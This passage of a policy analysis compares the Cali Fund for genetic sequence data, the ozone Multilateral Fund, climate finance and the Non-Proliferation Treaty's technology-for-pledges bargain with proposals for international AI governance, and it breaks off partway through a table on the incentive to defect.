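Countries failed to agree on this package in Rome in 2019, largely because of sequence data. The treaty's governing body tried again in Lima in November 2025, apparently also without agreement. Countries that hold many seeds have little reason to add more crops while companies can use the data for free, and companies don't want to subscribe at a rate they consider too high.

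### What the Cali Fund asks for

At a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, governments tried to avoid the tracing problem. They decided that a large company in a sector that benefits from sequence data should pay according to its size, whichever sequences it used. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), the text of that decision, lists the sectors:

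- pharmaceuticals
- food and health supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing
- information, scientific and technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence"

AI is therefore on the list, but only in connection with genetic data. A company that sells a model for designing proteins clearly belongs there, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot company does. Companies that make no direct or indirect use of sequence data are exempt, but governments did not say how a company would prove that it makes none. A chatbot company that had trained its model on sequences might have to count all its revenue because, according to Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*, the thresholds use a company's total sales and assets.

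A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. It should then pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue. The company chooses between them, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Guide for Parties*. Three invented companies show what this means:

| Company | Revenue | Profit | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit |
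|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed breeder | $60 million | $3 million | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Drug company | $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI company designing proteins, with $100 million in assets | $500 million | None | $500,000 | $0 |

The revenue rate is cheaper for any company with a profit margin above 10%, so the drug company would choose it and pay $10 million. Because companies can choose their rate, none has to pay more than 1% of its profit, and a fast-growing AI company that runs at a loss could owe nothing for years.

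Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, estimates that AstraZeneca would owe between $54 million and $88 million a year and GSK between $41 million and $46 million, based on their 2024 results. Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026) reports a Zero Carbon Analytics analysis which found that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid about $756 million on their 2025 results. That is less than half a per cent of their combined profit of $161 billion.

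At least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest for conservation and scientific capacity, mainly in developing countries.

#### Why payment is voluntary

Many African and Latin American countries wanted a legally binding scheme. Negotiating drafts contained the words "will" and "shall", but the final text says companies "should" contribute. Just before the conference, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade body, had sent the British government a letter urging it to postpone the details of the fund or, failing that, to support a voluntary scheme proposed by Japan and South Korea. Dwyer obtained the letter through a freedom of information request.

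The governments at Cali only invited each other to take measures that encourage payment. Stronger wording would not have been enough by itself, because a conference decision doesn't directly bind private companies. National parliaments would still have had to turn the decision into law.

### What companies have paid

The fund received nothing for its first nine months. In November 2025 TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation, paid $1,000. The company was too small to be asked to contribute, and its chief executive, Paul Oldham, described the payment as an "ice-breaker", according to Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025). By the end of the year the fund had earned $7 in interest and paid a $10 fee, which left $997, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report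 2025* (2026).

By 10 November 2026 the total had reached $10,588, from five small companies:

| Payer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prozomix (Britain) | $5,000 |
| E-BIOM (Belgium) | $1,085 |
| TierraViva AI (Britain) | $1,000 |
| Two other small companies | $3,503 |

No major drug, agricultural or biotechnology company had paid. The American biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks pledged a contribution in 2025 but had not paid by that December.

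The fund's designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. A 2026 study from the London School of Economics, *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, made the first company-by-company estimate. It identified 21,690 potential contributors, which would pay about $3.65 billion a year if all of them took part. A lower estimate of $929 million allows for uneven participation and differing use of the data. The fund has received about $1 for every $88,000 of that lower estimate.

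Astrid Schomaker, the convention's executive secretary, called the result disappointing but unsurprising for a new instrument that companies need time to trust, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. Large companies had not made even token payments after 21 months, which suggests that they lose nothing by waiting, although slow starts are normal and companies may well wait for final rules.

### Why companies hold back

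One obvious reason companies don't pay is that their rivals don't. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI says a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Donor governments have the same free-riding problem. The disadvantage is small, though, at most 1% of profit. The drug company in the example would lose half a per cent of its profit, far less than a firm might lose under a Windfall Clause with a 20% band.

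A compulsory levy would remove the disadvantage, yet the British trade body opposes one. In March 2025 it wrote that it "cannot over-emphasise the importance" of keeping payment voluntary, and asked Britain to discourage other countries from writing the scheme into national law. It also called the rates unrealistic. If companies worried mainly about unequal treatment, they would probably want the same rule for everyone, so the size of the payment and the precedent it sets probably matter more to them. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, thinks the hesitation comes mostly from industry bodies that want to avoid such precedents.

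The objection about double charging is stronger. Brazil, India and South Africa have their own rules on payment for genetic material. A company that pays the fund gets a certificate exempting it from further payments that year, but only under the Cali scheme. The scheme invites governments to align their own laws but doesn't require them to, so a cosmetics company could pay the fund $10 million and Brazil could still charge it. Friends of the Cali Fund, a group that includes Britain, Chile and Germany, wants a rule of "pay once, comply everywhere", but it can't change Brazilian or Indian law.

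Thambisetty replies that complaints about legal uncertainty would be more credible if industry bodies encouraged large companies to start paying. This addresses bad faith more than the legal problem, because a finance director who can't tell the board what the company would get for $10 million has a good reason to delay paying.

Companies also object to paying on total revenue when only some of their products depend on sequence data. GSK told the British government in 2024 that a simple charge on revenue could hold back new medicines. It preferred subscriptions for organisations that use the databases, with larger organisations paying more. Governments later adopted an option to pay on profit, which partly meets the objection to charging on revenue. A subscription would be fairer to light users, but the databases would have to identify their users, and a company can get the same sequence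 in many other ways.

Others want to know how the money will be spent, but governments had not yet agreed on a formula for dividing it. They had planned to adopt one at their conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The study of potential contributors found that the three proposed criteria (richness of species, origin of the data and need) would divide the money differently. Origin is especially unreliable because 84% of sequences have no country listed, so places whose samples lack labels would get less.

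In Yerevan, governments confirmed the recommended rates but left other rules for further talks, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. Their next conference is in Quito in 2028 (Carbon Brief, *COP17*, 2026).

### What would make payment expected

Governments need not wait for Quito. A country could charge every company that sells medicines, seeds or cosmetics in its market, wherever the company is based, and pass the money to the fund. Competitors in that market would pay on the same terms, as airlines do under the French ticket tax. A levy on domestic companies alone would recreate the disadvantage they complain about. The consultancy ICF estimated in 2024 that a compulsory 1% levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on sequence data would raise nearly £64 million a year. It expected some harm to innovation, but less than from a flat fee or subscription.

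Countries rich in species could make the certificate worth buying by accepting it in place of their own charges. Suppose the drug company in the example spends $15 million a year on separate national payments and the lawyers who handle them. If the certificate replaced all of those costs, the company could pay $10 million to the fund and save $5 million. It would break even if the certificate replaced two-thirds of them and lose money if it replaced less. Brazil and India would have to give up assured income for a share of a common fund that is still almost empty, so they would probably want large companies to pay first.

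Governments could also ask for a certificate when they award research grants or buy medicines. This would have more force than an appeal to goodwill because a company without a certificate could lose a grant or a sale. Similarly, flu vaccine makers pay WHO's network because they need its virus samples every year, but nobody can withhold a genetic sequence that is already online.

In June 2026, eight countries and the EU called for closer cooperation with business to secure payments to the Cali Fund, according to Carbon Pulse's *LCAW26* (2026). But in October, Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging such payments or was discussing one. The UN has suggested that technology platforms contribute voluntarily to its AI fund, which would have the same weakness.

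## The ozone fund and climate finance: similar donors, different results

The Cali Fund can only invite companies to pay, but the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries protect the ozone layer, relies on governments that each have an agreed share. By 2025 they had pledged more than $5.1 billion. Many of the same governments have had far more trouble with their 2009 promise to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020.

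### Why India and China held out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to cut them in a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but few made a commitment in the first years, according to *Operations of the Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1997), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

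India and China refused to join. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and now expected everyone else to buy more expensive substitutes. Their refusal mattered because two billion people lived in the two countries, and most did not yet own a refrigerator. If they had bought refrigerators that used CFCs, the added CFCs could have cancelled out much of what the rich countries cut.

The members created the Multilateral Fund at a 1990 meeting in London. The White House had resisted, mainly because it feared the fund would set a precedent for climate change. Under the final text, the fund is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental problems. Donors set a first budget of $160 million and promised another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

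### What the fund pays for

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a factory in India makes 200,000 refrigerators a year with CFCs. Equipment for a substitute costs $1.5 million, but the owner would have spent $300,000 on new machinery anyway. The substitute also adds 50 cents to the cost of each refrigerator, and the fund covers two years of this, or $200,000. The incremental cost is therefore $1.4 million. If a company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, the grant falls to $1.05 million.

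This rule limits what donors can owe, because no one can claim money for general development, and it leaves the recipient no worse off for joining. The fund also does not pay to convert capacity installed after July 1995, since a company could otherwise build a CFC factory just to be paid for closing it.

Every three years, the ozone fund's members set its total budget and each donor's percentage of it, a process called replenishment. The percentages follow the scale the UN uses for its own budget, according to the NDC Partnership, a climate and development network. The United States supplied about a quarter of the money in the 1990s, or $39 million a year (GAO, *International Environment*, 1997). A donor that wants to pay less has to argue for it in front of the others, which makes free riding harder than in a fund where each government chooses its own contribution.

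Nobody can force a donor to pay, though. In 1996, 22% of the contributions agreed for 1991 to 1996 were still unpaid, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*. More than half of the unpaid amount was for 1996, so donors were often late, but most did pay.

Recipients have as much say as donors in the ozone fund. Under the treaty text published by the Ozone Secretariat, if the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Seven countries from each group sit on the committee that approves projects. The 1994 seabed deal gave mining states a similar veto, but under the ozone treaty developing countries have one too.

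The treaty also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving the money. If donors stopped paying, recipients would have a good excuse to go back to the banned chemicals.

### What the money achieved

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026. It also reports that 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals have been eliminated, weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone. The fund had approved $4.5 billion by 2025, or about $9 per weighted kilogram. Developing countries have phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out at 99.5%.

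The fund also claims a climate benefit, because CFCs trap heat. It estimates that developing countries avoided emitting 51.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 1995 and 2021, at a cost of 7 cents a tonne. This overstates the fund's effect, because some of those cuts would have happened anyway as substitutes became cheaper.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a foam-making gas, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, now also exceed reported emissions. In November 2026 the members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

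### Less new money for ozone

The fund's record has not protected it from cuts in aid. At Kigali in November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, but $335 million of that was left over from earlier years. The $360 million in new contributions is almost a third less than in the previous round. It is also the lowest since the first budget, even before adjusting for inflation, judging by the list of past rounds in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund*, a 2026 report by the treaty's technical panel (TEAP).

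The panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Many delegates complained that the approved sum did not reflect real needs, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported. Donors could reply that the fund had not spent what it already had. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had criticised this underspending as "missed opportunities" a year earlier in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

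### The $100 billion climate promise

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, developed countries agreed to "mobilise" $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. They did not divide the sum among themselves, so a finance minister could endorse the total without accepting any particular share.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps the official count. It put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. In May 2024 it concluded that donors had met the goal in 2022, two years late.

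Critics dispute this conclusion, partly because the OECD counts loans at face value. Loans made up 69% of the public money in 2022. Suppose a government lends $100 million for 20 years at 2% interest, with the principal due at the end, to a country that would otherwise pay 6%. Discounted at 6%, the repayments are worth about $54 million, so the help is worth about $46 million. If the lender charged 6%, the help would be worth nothing, but the full $100 million would still count. The charity Oxfam tried to correct for this, and for projects that have little to do with climate, and estimated that the true value in 2022 was at most $35 billion.

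Donors also decide for themselves which projects count. In 2023 Reuters found that Italy had reported support for a retailer opening chocolate and ice-cream shops in Asia as climate finance, and Japan had reported financing for a coal power station in Bangladesh. Donors promised "new and additional" money, but there was no agreed baseline for measuring it. A minister who moves $50 million in aid from schools to solar panels raises the climate total without giving the recipient any more money.

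The 2009 text allowed loans and private investment, so donors who count them aren't breaking their word. But countries that expected grants received much less than the $100 billion total suggests. The ozone fund avoids most of this argument because it pays incremental costs, and each grant covers a defined change at a named factory.

In 2024 governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, as part of a call for $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–22 November 2024* (2024). If inflation averages 2.5%, $300 billion in 2035 will be worth about $230 billion in 2024 prices, or roughly twice the 2022 total. Minutes after the conference adopted the goal, India's delegate rejected the figure as too low. The text describes developed countries as "taking the lead", but again doesn't specify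 how much each should contribute.

#### The funds for adaptation and for damage

The UN's climate funds are closer to what poorer countries want. Grants make up 57% of the money the multilateral climate funds have approved since 2008, according to the tracking project Climate Funds Update (2026). But these funds depend on voluntary pledges. The Adaptation Fund, which helps countries cope with floods, drought and heat, seeks at least $300 million a year. At the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, it raised $50.2 million, more than half of it from Spain (Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*). The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing. The total could still rise. Lee (2026), writing for the fund in *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, said it would update the figure as new pledges came in.

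Governments agreed in 2022 to create another fund, for loss and damage, meaning harm that countries can no longer prevent by adapting. Donors had pledged about $770 million to it by mid-2025. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimate such losses in developing countries at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. In late 2025 the fund invited its first proposals, for $5 million to $20 million each, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. Its opening budget of $250 million would cover 12 to 50 projects. Donors had insisted on a statement that the arrangement does not involve liability or compensation, so no country is required to contribute.

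The United States has now largely left climate finance. It had pledged $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the UN climate funds, and had paid $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the rest in early 2025. The administration also gave up the US seat on the loss-and-damage fund's board. The United States formally left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, and that month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention.

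### Is the size of the bill the reason?

The simplest explanation is that protecting the ozone layer was cheap. Everything donors have pledged to the Multilateral Fund since 1991 equals about 16 days of climate finance at the 2022 rate. A US president can find $39 million a year without a fight over taxes, but an American share of $300 billion would compete with major domestic programmes.

A low target does not ensure that donors will meet it. The Adaptation Fund's target is $300 million a year, less than twice the $175 million a year in new money that donors approved for the ozone fund for 2024 to 2026, but donors gave the Adaptation Fund only a sixth of its target. Cost probably explains why nobody has tried to set compulsory shares for the whole climate goal, but it does not explain why the smaller climate funds fall short.

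### How many producers had to change

About twenty chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made roughly a quarter. Officials could list the factories, price each conversion and check whether a plant had closed. Consumers hardly noticed, because a refrigerator works much the same with a different gas. Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy and are burned in billions of engines, boilers and power stations, so climate donors have far more trouble seeing what their money changed.

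This difference also shows within the ozone fund. About 91% of the money it has approved for countries has gone to those that use large quantities of the chemicals, where a few factory projects achieve a great deal. In small countries, repair technicians handle most of the gases. Each country still needs trained customs officers, a licensing system and courses for those technicians, however little gas it uses. TEAP's report discusses why such countries may struggle with the next round of cuts.

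Having few producers makes results cheaper and easier to check, which helps a minister defend the spending, but it doesn't by itself give a government a reason to pay for another country's factories.

### What the donors got back

The donors had their own reason to support the ozone treaty. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in avoided harm, mainly deaths from skin cancer, even if nobody else cut them. If the other members did too, the gain rose to about $3.6 trillion. The estimate covers many decades and depends on how one values future lives, but the gap is so wide that more conservative assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), treats this calculation as the main reason the United States supported the ozone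 treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty that was expected to cost the country far more than it would gain.

Chemical companies also stood to gain, because DuPont and its British rival ICI were developing substitutes they could sell at a higher price once a treaty banned the old product. American companies still argue that the treaty benefits them. Kevin Fay, who runs an industry coalition, said in E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* that US support for the treaty helps "promote U.S. technology and U.S. industry and jobs around the globe". According to the Multilateral Fund, a donor may also spend up to 20% of its contribution on projects it arranges directly with a country it chooses, which can bring work to the donor's own firms.

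Donors benefit less from climate finance than from the ozone fund. If Germany pays for a wind farm in Kenya, the climate benefit is spread across the world, but if it pays for a sea wall in Bangladesh, nearly all the benefit stays there. Consistent with this, adaptation projects such as sea walls received only $32 billion of the $116 billion in climate finance in 2022. Suppliers of clean technology profit from climate finance, but more than 80% of the world's solar-panel manufacturing is in China, which has no obligation to contribute.

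The ozone fund is becoming a test of this explanation because it increasingly pays for a climate benefit. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, it also pays countries to use less of a newer group of refrigerants, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund's new money has fallen sharply, but falling aid budgets or the unspent money could each account for the drop, so it is only weak evidence for the explanation.

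### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol also penalizes countries that don't join by restricting trade with them. Members have had to ban CFC imports from non-members since 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*. The article's earlier wording also provided for a ban on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and barred developing members from exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993.

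The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Montreal versus Kyoto* (1999) and *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these measures were central to the treaty's success. Without a court to enforce it, a treaty has to be what he calls self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his earlier models, where cooperation would bring the largest gains, a treaty without extra incentives tends to attract only a few countries, and the rest free ride.

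Trade limits change that choice. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country $30 million a year and that it gets $10 million of benefit from its own cut. It enjoys everyone else's cuts in any case, so staying out is better by $20 million. Now suppose that it also gains $50 million a year from trade in refrigerators and similar goods, spread evenly over the world market, and that members and outsiders may not trade these goods with each other. If members make up a share *m* of the world market, joining gains it the trade with them and loses it the trade with outsiders:

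gain from joining = 50m − 50(1 − m) − 20 = 100m − 70 (in millions of dollars)

| Members' share of the world market | No trade limits | Trade limits | Trade limits, and a fund pays the $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | −50 | −30 |
| 50% | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −10 | +10 |
| 80% | −20 | +10 | +30 |
| 100% | −20 | +30 | +50 |

The country joins only if there are trade limits and members account for more than 70% of the market. The fund lowers that threshold to 50%. Below the threshold, the limits discourage joining, because a new member would cut itself off from most of its customers. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a large group of countries to join at the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

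Barrett also asks whether members would carry out the threat, since a trade ban hurts them as well. For CFCs they would, because without a ban production could move to countries outside the treaty and undo the members' cuts. The affected goods were also a small part of world trade.

Money seems to have mattered more to large, poor countries, and trade limits more to exporters. India and China, which had huge home markets and exported few refrigerators at the time, stayed out of the treaty despite its trade limits and joined only after the promise of money. South Korea, which depended on exports, joined in 1992 and has not drawn on the fund. Every UN member state has now joined, but the two measures worked together from the start, so nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

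#### Why climate has no equivalent

A similar ban would be much less credible for carbon. Almost everything is made with energy, so members would have to stop buying nearly all goods from outsiders. That would hurt their own consumers too much for governments to carry out the threat.

Smaller penalties might still work. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would charge a modest tariff on all imports from non-members. His modelling suggested that low tariffs could hold a large group together, but that this would get harder as members demanded deeper cuts. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods, but the charge applies by product, whether or not the exporting country belongs to a climate treaty. The UN climate talks first made room to discuss climate and trade in 2025, according to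 C2ES's *Key Negotiations & Related Outcomes of the UN Climate Conference* (2026). For the negotiations on plastic waste, *Non Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* urges governments to consider a complete ban on plastics imports from non-members to counter free riding.

The United States could leave the Paris agreement without facing trade restrictions under it, but leaving the Montreal Protocol would be costly. Observers did not expect the country to leave the protocol even when a House of Representatives bill proposed ending all American funding for it (Davidson, 2025, *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*).

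But the trade limits apply only to countries outside the treaty, so a member that stops paying can still sell refrigerators to everyone else. It loses only some goodwill and influence, along with contracts the fund might have brought its companies. In 2025 the House passed a $9 billion package of spending cuts that took back a large part of the American money for the Multilateral Fund, according to E&E News' *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*. Supporters of the cut argued that the treaty had met its original goals (CEI's *Latest rescissions bill finally kills spending on 1987 Montreal Protocol*). That is nearly true for CFCs, but members have since agreed to cut HFCs too, and that work is unfinished.

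## Nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation pledges

The ozone fund pays poorer countries to give up a chemical. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, instead promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounce nuclear weapons. Several proposals for AI copy this exchange, but ask countries to accept safety rules rather than renounce weapons.

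### The Baruch Plan

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many early plans for controlling nuclear energy started from this fact.

In March 1946 two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, sent President Truman a plan for an international authority that would own all the material needed for bombs. They thought inspections would not work as the main safeguard, according to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they also argued that the authority had to be a leading research body, because one that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a new threat.

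Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the UN on 14 June. The authority would still control every "dangerous" step from uranium mining to enrichment (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory and stop its own weapons programme while the Americans were still armed. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

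### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium to a new agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but most of the uranium and reactors moved through deals between individual governments. The agency did not open its own fuel bank until 2019, in Kazakhstan, with about enough uranium to refuel one large reactor.

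American and Soviet suppliers competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries, as AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recounts. Both governments wanted customers and allies, but they also feared that more countries would build bombs, so they supported the NPT.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but it sets no budget or deadline. The five nuclear-armed members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

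#### What recipients got

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme supports about 150 countries and territories. It trains radiotherapy staff, helps breed hardier crops and traces underground water. In the 1990s it helped eradicate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, from Zanzibar's main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

These are real benefits, but the budget is small. In the early 2020s the IAEA asked its members for about €90 million a year for the programme. An equal split would give each recipient about €600,000, less than many radiotherapy machines cost. Payment is voluntary, though the agency suggests a share for each member and members have usually paid most of the total. Recipients also pay 5% of the cost of their national projects.

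Inspections, by contrast, cost roughly €150 million a year, which the IAEA pays from compulsory dues. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades and want funding for cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable". They also complain that the five nuclear powers have not disarmed, and that suppliers refuse to sell them technology that Article IV gives them a right to.

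A country can also receive nuclear technical cooperation without renouncing the bomb, although renouncing it makes buying a reactor much easier. Pakistan never signed the NPT but receives technical cooperation from the IAEA, which offers it to its members whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but nine have them today. It is doubtful how much of this the peaceful technology explains. Japan and West Germany had American military protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

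### India's test and the suppliers' response

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. It then extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and, on 18 May 1974, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise.

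India had never joined the NPT, and no international inspectors watched the reactor. The test shows that a supplier cannot rely on a vague promise without inspections, but it is weaker evidence against the treaty's system. Treaty members have also cheated, however. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

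After India's test, seven supplier countries met in London and agreed on common export rules, which they published in 1978. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members. In 1992 it decided that buyers without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear activities to inspection, including those at plants they had built themselves. In 2008 it exempted India from this rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. India could then receive nuclear technology while keeping its weapons, though other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get it.

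### Four proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting countries trade freely in AI only if they enforce safety standards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a US-led coalition that shares AI with members and keeps chips from outsiders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or build advanced models for its members. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would restrict development of the most advanced AI to one international laboratory.

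| Proposal | What members get | Who checks | Why a frontier AI state might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Market access, and possibly chips | A new body checks governments, which check companies | Rivals cannot gain by having weaker rules |
| O'Keefe | Subsidised models, computing, training or cash | Expert inspectors, other members and powerful states' intelligence services | Fewer dangerous systems abroad, and an alternative to Chinese aid |
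| Ho and colleagues | Models suited to their needs | Possibly a separate governance organisation | Less pressure to race, and shared defences |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Scientific discoveries, later a share of the profits | Members check each other through cloud companies | Belief that an open race could end in catastrophe |

#### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. One possible standard is that governments require licences for companies that train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

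Trager and colleagues' model is aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country's safety oversight falls below international standards. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But software is harder to exclude than banks or airlines because it doesn't pass through customs.

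Certification could require a government to write the trade bans into its own law, so that they apply automatically. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, so governments leave it to each other. Under automatic bans, it would take political effort to spare the violator instead. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others could follow one after another.

National regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign officials would not see the trade secrets of OpenAI or Google. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them. This would let a poor country join cheaply, though certification alone would not give it any computers. Trager and colleagues assign the job of supplying them to the organisation or a separate body, but say little about how this would work.

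#### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who also led the work on the Windfall Clause, is more explicit that the countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially in the global South. Each recipient could choose the benefits that suited it, such as cheaper access to models or chips reserved for running them. The United States and its allies could make the offer because they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software.

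O'Keefe acknowledges gaps in the plan. Nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at a price that members would accept, and nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Arms control bodies are also chronically short of money. Above all, the plan depends on non-members having no other source of chips. O'Keefe writes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China were a member. Huawei's progress makes this a practical concern.

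#### A common supplier and a single laboratory

The Frontier AI Collaborative would resemble Gavi. It would pool public money, negotiate with AI developers and adapt models to languages and needs that companies neglect. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Like Dennis and colleagues, they doubt that access alone would be enough of an incentive.

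A bigger difficulty is that a model strong enough to attract members, or to help them find weaknesses in their power grids, could also help an attacker. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for this reason. The Collaborative would have to decide which governments to trust with such a model.

MAGIC comes closest to the Baruch Plan. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the same threshold as Trager and colleagues, 10²⁴ calculations, which is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Trager and colleagues would license training above the threshold, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would ban it outside MAGIC's laboratory. Many countries would join the ban and few people would see the laboratory's research, but its first products might be medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on to every member.

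Frontier states would give up the most. American companies would have to stop the work that most of their value depends on, and the US government would have to trust a laboratory it didn't control. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries passing national bans first, so they assume that the hardest government to persuade has already agreed.

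### Can sharing spread the danger?

O'Keefe's version of the Indian problem is a country that joins, collects chips and model weights, and then leaves the agreement with them. How tempting this is depends on what the country can keep. Suppose that membership brings a country $100 million of benefits a year, and that following the safety rules costs it $30 million:

| Year | Stays in | Leaves, after receiving only online access | Leaves, after receiving chips and weights |
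|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 million | $0 | $80 million |
| 2 | $70 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 3 | $70 million | $0 | $0 |

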